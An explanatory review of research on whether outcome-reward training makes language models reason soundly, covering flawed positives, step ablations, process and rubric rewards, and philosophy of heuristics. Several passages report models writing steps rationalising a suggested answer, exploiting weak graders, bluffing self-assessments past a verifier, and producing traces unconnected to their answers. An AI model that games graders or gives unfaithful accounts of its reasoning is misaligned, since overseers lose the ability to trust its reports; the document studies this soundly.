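Most of these models answered without writing a trace. Dalton instead compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3-Instruct saved at successive stages of training, the last of which was RLVR. Probes could recover the carries in an addition from the model's internal states about equally well before and after RLVR. Dalton then tried to flip a carry inside the model, using 64 pairs of problems in which this should change only one digit. The better of two patching methods produced the expected answer in 1.6 percent of cases at the earliest stage and 12.5 percent after RLVR. The model may not use carries as column addition does, or the method may have missed where the model stores them.

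The written steps changed more. Traces from the RLVR version led to more accurate answers, whichever version was given them. Hiding the step that applied a carry from this version did no more damage than hiding a random step. Also hiding the preceding step, where the model had calculated the carry, did more damage than hiding a random pair, so the information was apparently available in both steps. Dalton knows of no study that has shown that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

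*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training may change a small number of decisions. RLVR raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. The result fits the earlier theoretical account that outcome rewards shift a model between strategies it already has, but it does not show whether the new choices lead to sounder derivations.

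### Which steps the answer depends on

If a model's answer depends on its trace, changing an important step should change the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered the numbers in one step at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two changes to score the step. If the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.88 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second, the step's score would be (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06.

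On the MATH problems, about 35 percent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored almost nothing (0.005 or less). The figure was nearly 60 percent for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative". Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps. When Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, its average trace on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent.

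It may be too strong to call a step "decorative" because hiding it doesn't change the answer. Dalton's experiment shows that hiding one step can be harmless because another contains the same information. A check that confirms a correct result also leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model would have responded if the check had failed.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used only problems that the models usually failed without a reasoning trace, so correct answers usually depended on the trace. They cut each trace at the first point where it was enough to produce the answer, then removed as many steps as they could while keeping the answer correct. Across five models, an average of 18 to 31 percent of the steps remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose which steps to remove, 31 to 43 percent remained, so the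 result depends on the method and does not identify one fixed set of essential steps. Probes of the models' activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80 percent accuracy, before the model had written the steps that followed. Gemini, reading only the text, was at most 60 percent accurate.

These experiments test what the model needs to reach the answer, which differs from what a reader needs to verify it. Deleting the case x = 0 from a proof may leave the model's answer unchanged but makes the proof incomplete.

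Models can also recover from damage to a trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through correct solutions and inserted false facts, faulty steps or irrelevant text. The models, especially the larger ones, usually still reached the right answer, though early changes did more harm. They often expressed doubt and wrote much longer traces, which suggests they were repairing the damage instead of ignoring the trace. However, paraphrasing a trace without changing its meaning removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, so the models depended on wording as well as logical content. All nine could already solve every problem in the test, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

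*Thought Anchors* (2025) similarly finds that sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty influence the outcome more than sentences that carry out calculations.

Models sometimes choose their steps to fit an answer they already have. Barez and colleagues describe a case from the Anthropic study in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation containing the value 0.8, and the internal graph showed that it had chosen 0.8 because this would lead to 4. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts traces short at successive points to measure how much the answer depends on them, and concludes that outcome rewards alone do not reliably prevent such gaps between trace and answer. The paper suggests that models may be able to solve some of the tasks without any trace.

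### From short sums to long proofs

A long proof requires a model to choose a strategy, keep track of assumptions and notice missing cases. None of the arithmetic circuits covers these tasks. A model that adds by imprecise rules could therefore still write a valid proof that contains no sums, and adding perfectly would not stop it from treating three examples as proof of a general claim.

A simple mechanism can also be sound. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tests several mechanisms in a model that completes sequences of algebraic facts. One is copying. If the sequence already states that a times b is c, the model can repeat c when a times b appears again. This is pattern matching, but it is sound as long as the stated fact is true. Another is to copy the answer from b times a, which is sound only in systems where the order of multiplication does not matter. To judge a model that copies, one therefore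 has to know which systems it will be given.

Interventions can't guarantee that a mechanism never fails. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains, patching and ablation support claims about effects over a set of prompts, such as an average change in probability. An average can hide exceptions. The base-2 Fermat test, for example, is reliable overall but passes 341, which is composite. For addition of two whole numbers below 100, anyone can run a model on all 10,000 sums and look for errors without knowing anything about its circuits. It isn't possible to check every proof this way, so researchers would need to show both what the mechanism does and why it can't fail.

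## Training experiments that score the derivation as well as the answer

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model guessed it or proved it. If developers want models to write derivations, the obvious remedy is to reward the steps too, and researchers tried this before reasoning models existed.

### Word problems in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback by training a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned from final answers alone. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on those that reached the correct answer, and the cycle repeated. Another version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions from the dataset.

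At test time, each version again generated 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a reward model, a second model that estimates how good a solution is. Some reward models were trained on final answers, others on human labels for each step. Annotators then checked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each system that had reached the correct answer.

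| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
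| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems were about equally accurate, but flawed positives were much more common in the one trained only on answers. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly answered 12.

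Unexpectedly, a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with labels for the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the answers-only model on such a reward model's scores, instead of rewarding correct answers directly, its flawed share fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They warn that this may not carry over to subjects where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

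The starting model also mattered. When outcome training began from the model that had imitated written solutions, and a reward model chose the final solution, only 3.7 percent of correct answers had flawed derivations. Outcome training apparently did little harm to the sound reasoning the model had already learned. All these percentages are rough. The 12.4 percent figure falls to 2.1 percent if an error counts only when both annotators marked it, and rises to 22.8 percent if one annotator is enough.

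In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues also trained reward models to score individual steps. But large-scale training of reasoning models rewarded answers instead.

### A smaller reward for flawed positives

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how many flawed positives an outcome reward reinforces. They had three models attempt mathematics problems and used another model, Qwen3-32B, to check them for invalid steps. Between 20 and 40 percent of the correct attempts were flawed. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct attempts stayed near 30 percent.

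Ding and colleagues argue that flawed positives help a model early in training and hold it back later. They sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of training, and found that flawed positives were most common on the problems it seldom solved. This shows an effect of difficulty, which is not quite the same as an effect of training time. More direct support comes from a training run in which flawed positives earned the same penalty as wrong answers. That model improved more slowly at first and then overtook the ordinary version on the 2024 AIME.

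Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), pays +1 for a sound correct attempt, 0 for a flawed positive and −1 for a wrong answer. As in DeepSeek's method, training then compares each attempt with the others in its group. These are the advantages in two groups of eight:

| Group | Mean reward | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
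| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.5 | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Training reinforces the flawed attempts in the first group, because they score above the average, and discourages them in the second. An ordinary outcome reward would reinforce them in both groups, with an advantage of +1.29 in the first and +0.38 in the second.

On each problem, FAPO switches from reinforcing a heuristic to discouraging it as soon as sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. The number of flawed attempts, which reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, doesn't matter. If a model gets seven attempts right by a heuristic and one wrong, and never finds a sound derivation, FAPO still reinforces the heuristic.

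Ding and colleagues tested the value of the early flawed positives by varying the point of the switch in the 7-billion-parameter model. The default scored 36.8, compared with 32.1 for an ordinary outcome reward. Waiting until sound attempts were twice as common as wrong ones lowered the score to 34.6, and switching when they were only half as common raised it to 39.6. By the paper's formula, that last setting gives a flawed positive a reward of −1/3. The best version thus rewarded heuristics least, though still more than wrong answers.

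This training requires a detector fast enough to check every attempt that reaches the correct answer. Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench to test detectors on solutions with correct answers. The small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9 percent of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4 percent of those it flagged were actually flawed, partly because it flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. The researchers then trained it further on labels from Qwen3-32B, with a reward that depended on both the verdict and where the detector located the error. If the first error in a ten-step solution was at step 4 and the detector marked step 6, it lost 0.2 of the 1 point available. Without this penalty, a detector could earn the full reward by guessing "flawed" without finding the error. After training, the detector caught 91.4 percent of the flawed solutions, and 87.5 percent of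 those it flagged were flawed. Both figures were slightly better than Qwen3-32B's.

With this detector, the team trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The table compares it with the same model trained on outcomes alone.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
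| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Average accuracy across six tests, including one of programming, rose from 51.0 to 54.8 percent. On AIME 2024, the share of attempts that were both correct and sound rose from about 33 to 39 percent, a larger gain than in accuracy alone. Results on the multiple-choice test barely changed, and nearly half of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. With only a few options to choose from, a model can often reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

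Qwen3-32B judged which solutions counted as flawed in these shares and had also labeled the detector's training data, so the comparison partly tests whether the model had learned to write solutions that Qwen3-32B accepts. Human reviewers checked 60 solutions with correct answers from each model and found 15 flawed after outcome training and nine after FAPO. This difference is in the same direction, but the numbers are small.

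### A marking scheme for every problem

Mang and colleagues, whose catalogue of flaws includes the "miracle step", went further and stopped rewarding the final answer directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubrics award points for steps that flawed positives lack, such as checking that a divisor is not zero or proving that no other solutions exist, and are meant to accept any valid method. Gemini also scored sample solutions, and a small model was trained to reproduce its scores. The small model's scores then served as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems.

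The team measured the results with Verified Pass@N, the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, the score was 26.7 percent after outcome training and 62.6 percent after rubric training. When only the answer had to be correct, the scores were 57.9 and 83.9 percent, so rubric training improved the reasoning without reducing the share of problems answered correctly.

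It also changed which flaws appeared in correct solutions:

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The increase in the last row probably comes from longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. For someone worried about heuristics, more harmless slips are a good trade for fewer miracle steps, because a harmless slip leaves the method of a real derivation intact, while a miracle step has no method behind it.

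Gemini both shaped the reward and verified the results, which is a reason to doubt them. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They can't say how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics and how much from having Gemini as a teacher. To find out, they would have had to let Gemini score steps directly, which would have taken roughly 200 calls per problem instead of one.

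### Evidence that rewarding answers is enough

The best experimental case for outcome rewards comes from Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that these rewards favor valid traces under certain conditions. They were responding to the finding that RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but that the untrained model often catches up when given hundreds of attempts. Some researchers had concluded from this that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent.

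Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's late successes were guesses, so they defined CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct trace. Suppose that four of eight attempts reach the right answer but only one of those four has a correct trace. Two attempts drawn at random from the eight include a correct answer 79 percent of the time, and include a correct answer with a correct trace 25 percent of the time.

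The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained further on outcomes alone, and used a small DeepSeek model to judge each reasoning trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K as K, the number of attempts, grew. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. Its lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

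Judging errors matter a great deal in such a measure. If a model answers a problem correctly in 20 of 1,024 attempts, but all 20 solutions are flawed, a judge that wrongly passes 5 percent of flawed solutions has a 64 percent chance of passing at least one. But this error mostly helps the model that guesses more, so it would have narrowed the trained model's lead. The lead also held when a trace passed only if the judge approved it every time it was checked.

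This result can be true alongside Ding and colleagues' finding that flawed positives stay at a constant 30 percent of correct answers. Suppose that accuracy rises from 40 to 70 percent during training while 30 percent of correct attempts remain flawed. Sound solutions then rise from 28 to 49 percent of all attempts, and flawed positives from 12 to 21 percent. The model produces many more valid derivations, but a correct answer is no better evidence of a valid derivation than before.

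Wen and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the training themselves: the share of correct attempts with sound derivations also rose, starting from the earliest steps. Their model was larger than the one Ding and colleagues tracked and their judge was different, and either could explain the disagreement. The increase was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions were still flawed. Because so few answers were wrong, an outcome reward provided little further training signal on those problems.

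Wen and colleagues compared outcome training with no training, but not with a reward for steps. Ding's and Mang's teams compared outcome training with rewards for steps and found that scoring the steps produced more correct answers and more solutions that were sound, though not every reward for steps has achieved both.

### Traces that the answer does not need

Outcome training may also produce traces that play no part in reaching the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests this on 40 kinds of puzzle, using two measures of a trace's role.

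- **Causal importance** compares the model's probability of giving its final answer after the full trace with the probability when the trace stops early, averaged over all stopping points. If the model has settled on its answer before it starts writing, the score is near zero.
- **Sufficiency** asks whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears, then have a second model answer once with the question in view and once without it. The trace passes if both answers agree.

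RLVR made the small model Qwen2.5-3B more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. To test whether the model needed its traces, the researchers trained another copy to answer immediately. This copy did about 5 points better on average on tasks where both measures had ended up very low, but 18 points worse on the others. Models in the experiments with corrupted traces similarly solved short problems regardless of what they wrote beforehand.

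Two remedies worked. In one, the researchers first trained the model on 64 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini for eight of the worst tasks. With this step, causal importance ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency rose from under 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy improved too. In the other, they added either measure to the reward, which raised both measures without lowering accuracy. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, they removed paraphrases of the question and scored the traces again. The gains remained, which removed most of the concern.

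Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A trace that reduces 16/64 by cancelling the 6s could pass both, since the model may depend on the cancellation and any reader can repeat it to get 1/4. Rewarding high scores on these measures makes a trace more useful to an auditor, but the auditor still has to check the steps.

### Guesses after an inconclusive trace

Sometimes a model reasons for a long time, runs out of ideas and guesses. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect such guesses without reading the steps. They kept the first 90 percent of a trace, had the model finish it again several times, and counted how often the model reached the right answer.

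For short, correct attempts at hard problems, the new endings were right only 74 percent of the time on average. An outcome reward had therefore been giving full credit to traces that did not reliably lead to the right answer. Conversely, many wrong attempts had traces from which the model usually got the answer right.

Double-rollout training replaces the original reward with the average score of eight new endings to the same trace. A correct guess whose trace leads to the right answer in two of the eight endings gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 1. A wrong answer after a good trace can get 0.875, and the algorithm then normally replaces the wrong ending with one of the correct ones before the model learns from it. The method roughly doubles the computation needed to generate attempts.

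Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 95.4 percent on AIME 2026 after training with this method, compared with 91.5 percent after ordinary GRPO and 89.6 percent before either kind of training. The 3.9-point gain over GRPO is about one of the year's 30 problems, and Qian and colleagues used scores on the same tests to choose which saved version of each model to report. A Qwen model gained only one point over GRPO on AIME 2026. On programming problems, the method beat GRPO in three of four comparisons and trailed by 0.2 points in the fourth.

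The method penalizes unreliable heuristics, which reach the right answer by luck, but not reliable ones, even if they are unsound. For example, if a model concludes that 13 is prime because it passes the base-2 Fermat test, every new ending will repeat that conclusion, and the trace will keep its full reward.

### Training on proofs

A proof task may have no final answer to reward. DeepSeek left the steps unscored when it trained R1, but it later built a model, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, that learns from judgments of whole proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a language model, the verifier, to predict these scores and list the faults it found.

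The verifier could give the right score but report faults that did not exist, just as a model can reach the right answer through invented steps. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding this model's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the same model, and left the accuracy of its scores unchanged.

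The proof writer had to produce a proof and then assess it. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. The table shows the reward if the written self-assessment is otherwise perfect.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
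| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure scores higher than a bluff that the verifier catches. But a bluff that gets through can score the full 1.00, so bluffing is the better policy if it works more than about 24 percent of the time. The scheme therefore depends on the verifier continuing to catch bluffs as the writer improves. Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs, and labeled the difficult ones by running many checks on each. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

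Human experts graded the contest results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that it had learned more than how to score well with its verifier. But it also relied heavily on search, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each 64 times, and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds. In a separate comparison on 91 easier problems, without revision, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier graded the proofs.

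The risk remains in later systems. Nvidia's entry in the 2026 olympiad also used a model to verify its proofs, and that model scored the two failed proofs too highly.

A proof checker such as Lean can supply the reward instead. A formal proof then gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The success rate of invalid derivations, β in the theory, becomes zero, so training has no flawed positives to reinforce. The model could still use heuristics to guide its search, but not as steps in the proof. For example, it could use the Fermat test to decide which numbers are worth trying to prove prime, but a formal proof that 13 is prime could not rest on that test.

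This arrangement also has weaknesses. Someone must translate the problem into formal language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker verifies a proof of the wrong statement. The informal trace that comes before the formal proof is not scored, so it can remain as unsound as before. And if the model hardly ever writes a proof that the checker accepts, every attempt in nearly every group scores zero, and the model learns almost nothing.

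### Learning what the grader accepts

Most rewards for steps come from an imperfect grader, and a model can raise its score by exploiting the grader's flaws. Ding and colleagues saw this in one experiment, where they rewarded the model for the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, which left gaps in its reasoning. After some early gains, its progress stalled.

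Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, may have run into a similar problem with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. GPT-4o supplied the error analysis. The main results were:

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces (45 questions) |
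|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The paper's abstract says the steps-only reward produced more valid steps, but the paper's table shows that the model trained with it had the fewest valid traces, even though it was the most accurate. Its solutions were long and often contradicted themselves, which makes sense if the reward checks for matching numbers and not the logic that connects them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the gap between 22 and 40 percent is only eight traces. The 60 percent for the mixed reward is harder to explain by chance in the choice of questions, though another training run might not reproduce it.

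The quality of the grader makes a large difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a grader checked answers to medical questions against a list of criteria, with a panel of other models as the reference. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of its credit that the panel would not have given started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points during training. The trained model's performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger grader, the model was still improving at the end of training.

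Medical advice is harder to grade than mathematics, so these rates may not apply to derivations. But the graders in the mathematical experiments could also be exploited. Of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' reward model scored ten out of ten, 17.6 percent were flawed. They kept that reward model fixed and trained against it for 200 steps, the same number at which the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked. Steps in such different experiments are not equivalent, and only a longer run could show whether the rubric-trained model would learn to exploit its grader's errors.

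## Arguments for and against requiring sound reasoning

Scoring derivations takes more work than scoring answers, and a model usually needs more time to derive an answer than to guess it. Whether the extra work and time are worthwhile depends on how often each method fails and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a company can have its model answer questions with a heuristic or a full derivation. Most of the questions resemble those the model trained on, and the rest are unusual. An error costs 1,000 units.

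| | Heuristic | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on usual problems | 1% | 2% |
| Errors on unusual problems | 40% | 2% |
| Extra cost per problem | 0 | 5 |

The derivation has an error rate because the model can slip while attempting one. If u is the share of unusual problems, the expected costs per problem are:

- heuristic: 1,000 × [0.01(1 − u) + 0.40u] = 10 + 390u
- derivation: 5 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 25

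The heuristic and the derivation have equal losses when u, the share of problems that are unusual, is 15/390, or about 3.8 percent. At 5 percent, the heuristic's loss is 29.5 and the derivation's is 25.

If fewer than about 2.6 percent of problems are unusual, the heuristic makes fewer errors overall, so it would be the better choice even if deriving the answer took no extra work. If 5 percent are unusual, deriving the answer lowers the error rate only from 2.95 to 2 percent, which justifies the extra 5 units of work only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 526 units, so a student checking homework and an engineer sizing a beam could reasonably make different choices.

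The company may not know u, and u can change. An attacker who picks the problems, as in the attacks on primality tests, can make all of them unusual. The heuristic then costs 400 per problem, while the derivation still costs 25.

### Simple rules and scarce data

The lower error rate on usual problems is a realistic assumption, at least for some kinds of question. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) dispute the common view that heuristics always sacrifice accuracy to save effort. One of their examples is take-the-best, which can be used to guess which of two cities has more inhabitants. It checks cues one at a time, such as whether a city has a major-league soccer team, starting with the cue that has the best record. It guesses from the first cue that distinguishes the two cities and ignores the rest.

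Across 20 studies, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the best weight for every cue. It looked up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Counting the cues in favor of each option also beat regression, which did better only on the data used to fit it.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a formula from statistics:

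prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the true pattern and what a method learns on average over many samples. Variance measures how much the result changes from one sample to the next. Suppose a crude rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, their expected squared errors (bias squared plus variance) are 5 and 9, so the crude rule is more accurate. If nine times as much data cuts each variance to a ninth, the errors become about 4.1 and 1, and the flexible method is more accurate.

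The argument therefore favors heuristics only in some conditions, as Gigerenzer and Brighton stress. They call the rationality of heuristics "ecological, not logical", meaning that it depends on how well a rule fits its environment. In one of their artificial environments, the take-the-best heuristic performed worse than a more elaborate version of itself.

It also applies better to forecasting than to mathematics. Having a soccer team does not entail having a large population, so no method can derive the answer from the cues, and every method has to estimate it. A well-posed mathematics problem contains the information needed to settle it. A valid derivation estimates nothing from a sample, so it has no variance of this kind.

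The formula may still matter for what a model learns in training. The model has little data on unusual problems, and a simple rule is more likely to carry over to them than a large set of finely tuned patterns. In arithmetic, though, the simple rule may well be the sound algorithm, since column addition is shorter to state than the hundreds of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

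### Whether reliability justifies a belief

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argues that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. This theory, known as reliabilism, closely connects being right often with having good reason to believe something, though a philosopher might object that the two are not the same. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also need not be able to defend the belief. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing the fact.

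Goldman's theory is about people, so applying it to a model means treating the model's answers as something like beliefs. If we do that, a model that reliably recalls a formula is justified in using it, even if it can't derive it.

The theory gives no such support to lucky answers. Goldman's examples of unreliable processes include guesswork, hasty generalization and confused reasoning. He imagines Nelson, who comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief is unjustified, even though a mathematical truth could not have been false. If Nelson wrote out his reasoning, a grader would call it a flawed positive.

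Goldman requires reasoning from earlier beliefs to be conditionally reliable, meaning that if the inputs are true, the outputs usually are too. This is a weak standard for a long solution because the risk of error grows with each step, whereas valid steps preserve truth however many there are. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 99 percent chance of preserving truth, errors are independent, and one error makes the conclusion wrong. The conclusion is then right only 60.5 percent of the time, even though each step is highly reliable.

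The theory also doesn't make clear which process produced a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls this the generality problem and gives the example of a man who sees a maple tree through his window. The process could be described as vision or as seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each description may have a different reliability. The invented heuristic has the same problem. It is right 99 percent of the time on usual problems and 60 percent on unusual ones, so if 5 percent of problems are unusual, it is right 97.05 percent of the time overall. Someone who has just received its answer to an unusual problem needs the 60 percent figure, but a benchmark average gives 97.05 percent.

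Some philosophers reply that the relevant process is the psychological procedure being used, together with the conditions that affect its accuracy. Others would classify processes as people ordinarily do, and cite evidence that people largely agree on these classifications. A reliabilist can also respond that rival theories face versions of the same problem. None of these replies gives a developer a way to recognize an unusual problem in advance, but the psychological approach suggests measuring accuracy under the conditions that affect the model's method, instead of taking one average.

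Even a perfectly reliable method may not justify the beliefs it produces. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power never fails but who has no evidence that he has it. If the power leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, BonJour argues, that belief is unjustified. A person who receives an unexplained answer from an untested model is in a similar position.

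One reliabilist reply is that people keep mental lists of processes with good track records and judge beliefs by those lists. Clairvoyance is not on the approved list, but a heuristic could be added if it passed tests, provided it could have failed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Roxanne, who reads her gas gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and counts the reading as accurate. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. A developer who lets a model confirm its own answers can get the same kind of evidence.

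### Guessing in mathematics

Mathematicians guess constantly, even though their standards of proof are high. George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote extensively about problem solving, defended the practice. In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, he describes all knowledge outside mathematics and formal logic as conjecture, some of it very reliable. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that he considered heuristics indispensable for finding a proof but thought that checking one requires analysis. In a passage quoted on the website Quotewise, he says that mathematics teaching must leave room for guesses if learning mathematics resembles inventing it at all; the same could be true of training a model.

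*Is it plausible* (2023) retells one of Pólya's examples. Leonhard Euler was interested in a conjecture because it would have let him prove that every whole number is a sum of three triangular numbers. The triangular numbers are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and 17, for instance, is 1 + 6 + 10. Nobody had published a proof of this consequence, but Euler believed it, which made the conjecture more plausible to him.

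If A implies B and B turns out to be true, it is invalid to deduce that A is true, because a false statement can have true consequences. But learning that B is true does make A more probable, changing its probability from P(A) to P(A)/P(B). For example, if A had a probability of 0.3 and B had a probability of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.6. That doesn't prove A, but it may be a good reason to spend a month trying to prove it.

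In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether heuristic arguments could have exact standards of their own. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center and were interested in questions too hard to settle by proof, including some about machine learning systems. Their central principle is that if nothing is known about how two events are related, one should provisionally treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate the probability that both occur.

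Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This count grows without limit as N increases, which suggests there are infinitely many pairs. Known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent, mainly because x + 2 is always odd when x is an odd prime.

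The estimate can be far off in a short range. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. More seriously, if we replace x + 2 with x + 1, the same argument implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. They still consider the method a good source of best guesses. Based on a random sample of open problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Such an argument also gives a reason for its conclusion, unlike checking a few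 cases and extending the pattern.

A proof checker needs only one valid proof to accept a statement. Its heuristic equivalent, an estimator, would use all the arguments offered so far and revise its estimate as new ones arrived. Christiano and colleagues list properties such an estimator should have and know of none that has them all. They believe every existing precise version would also accept spurious arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) found little earlier work on formal rules for heuristic arguments.

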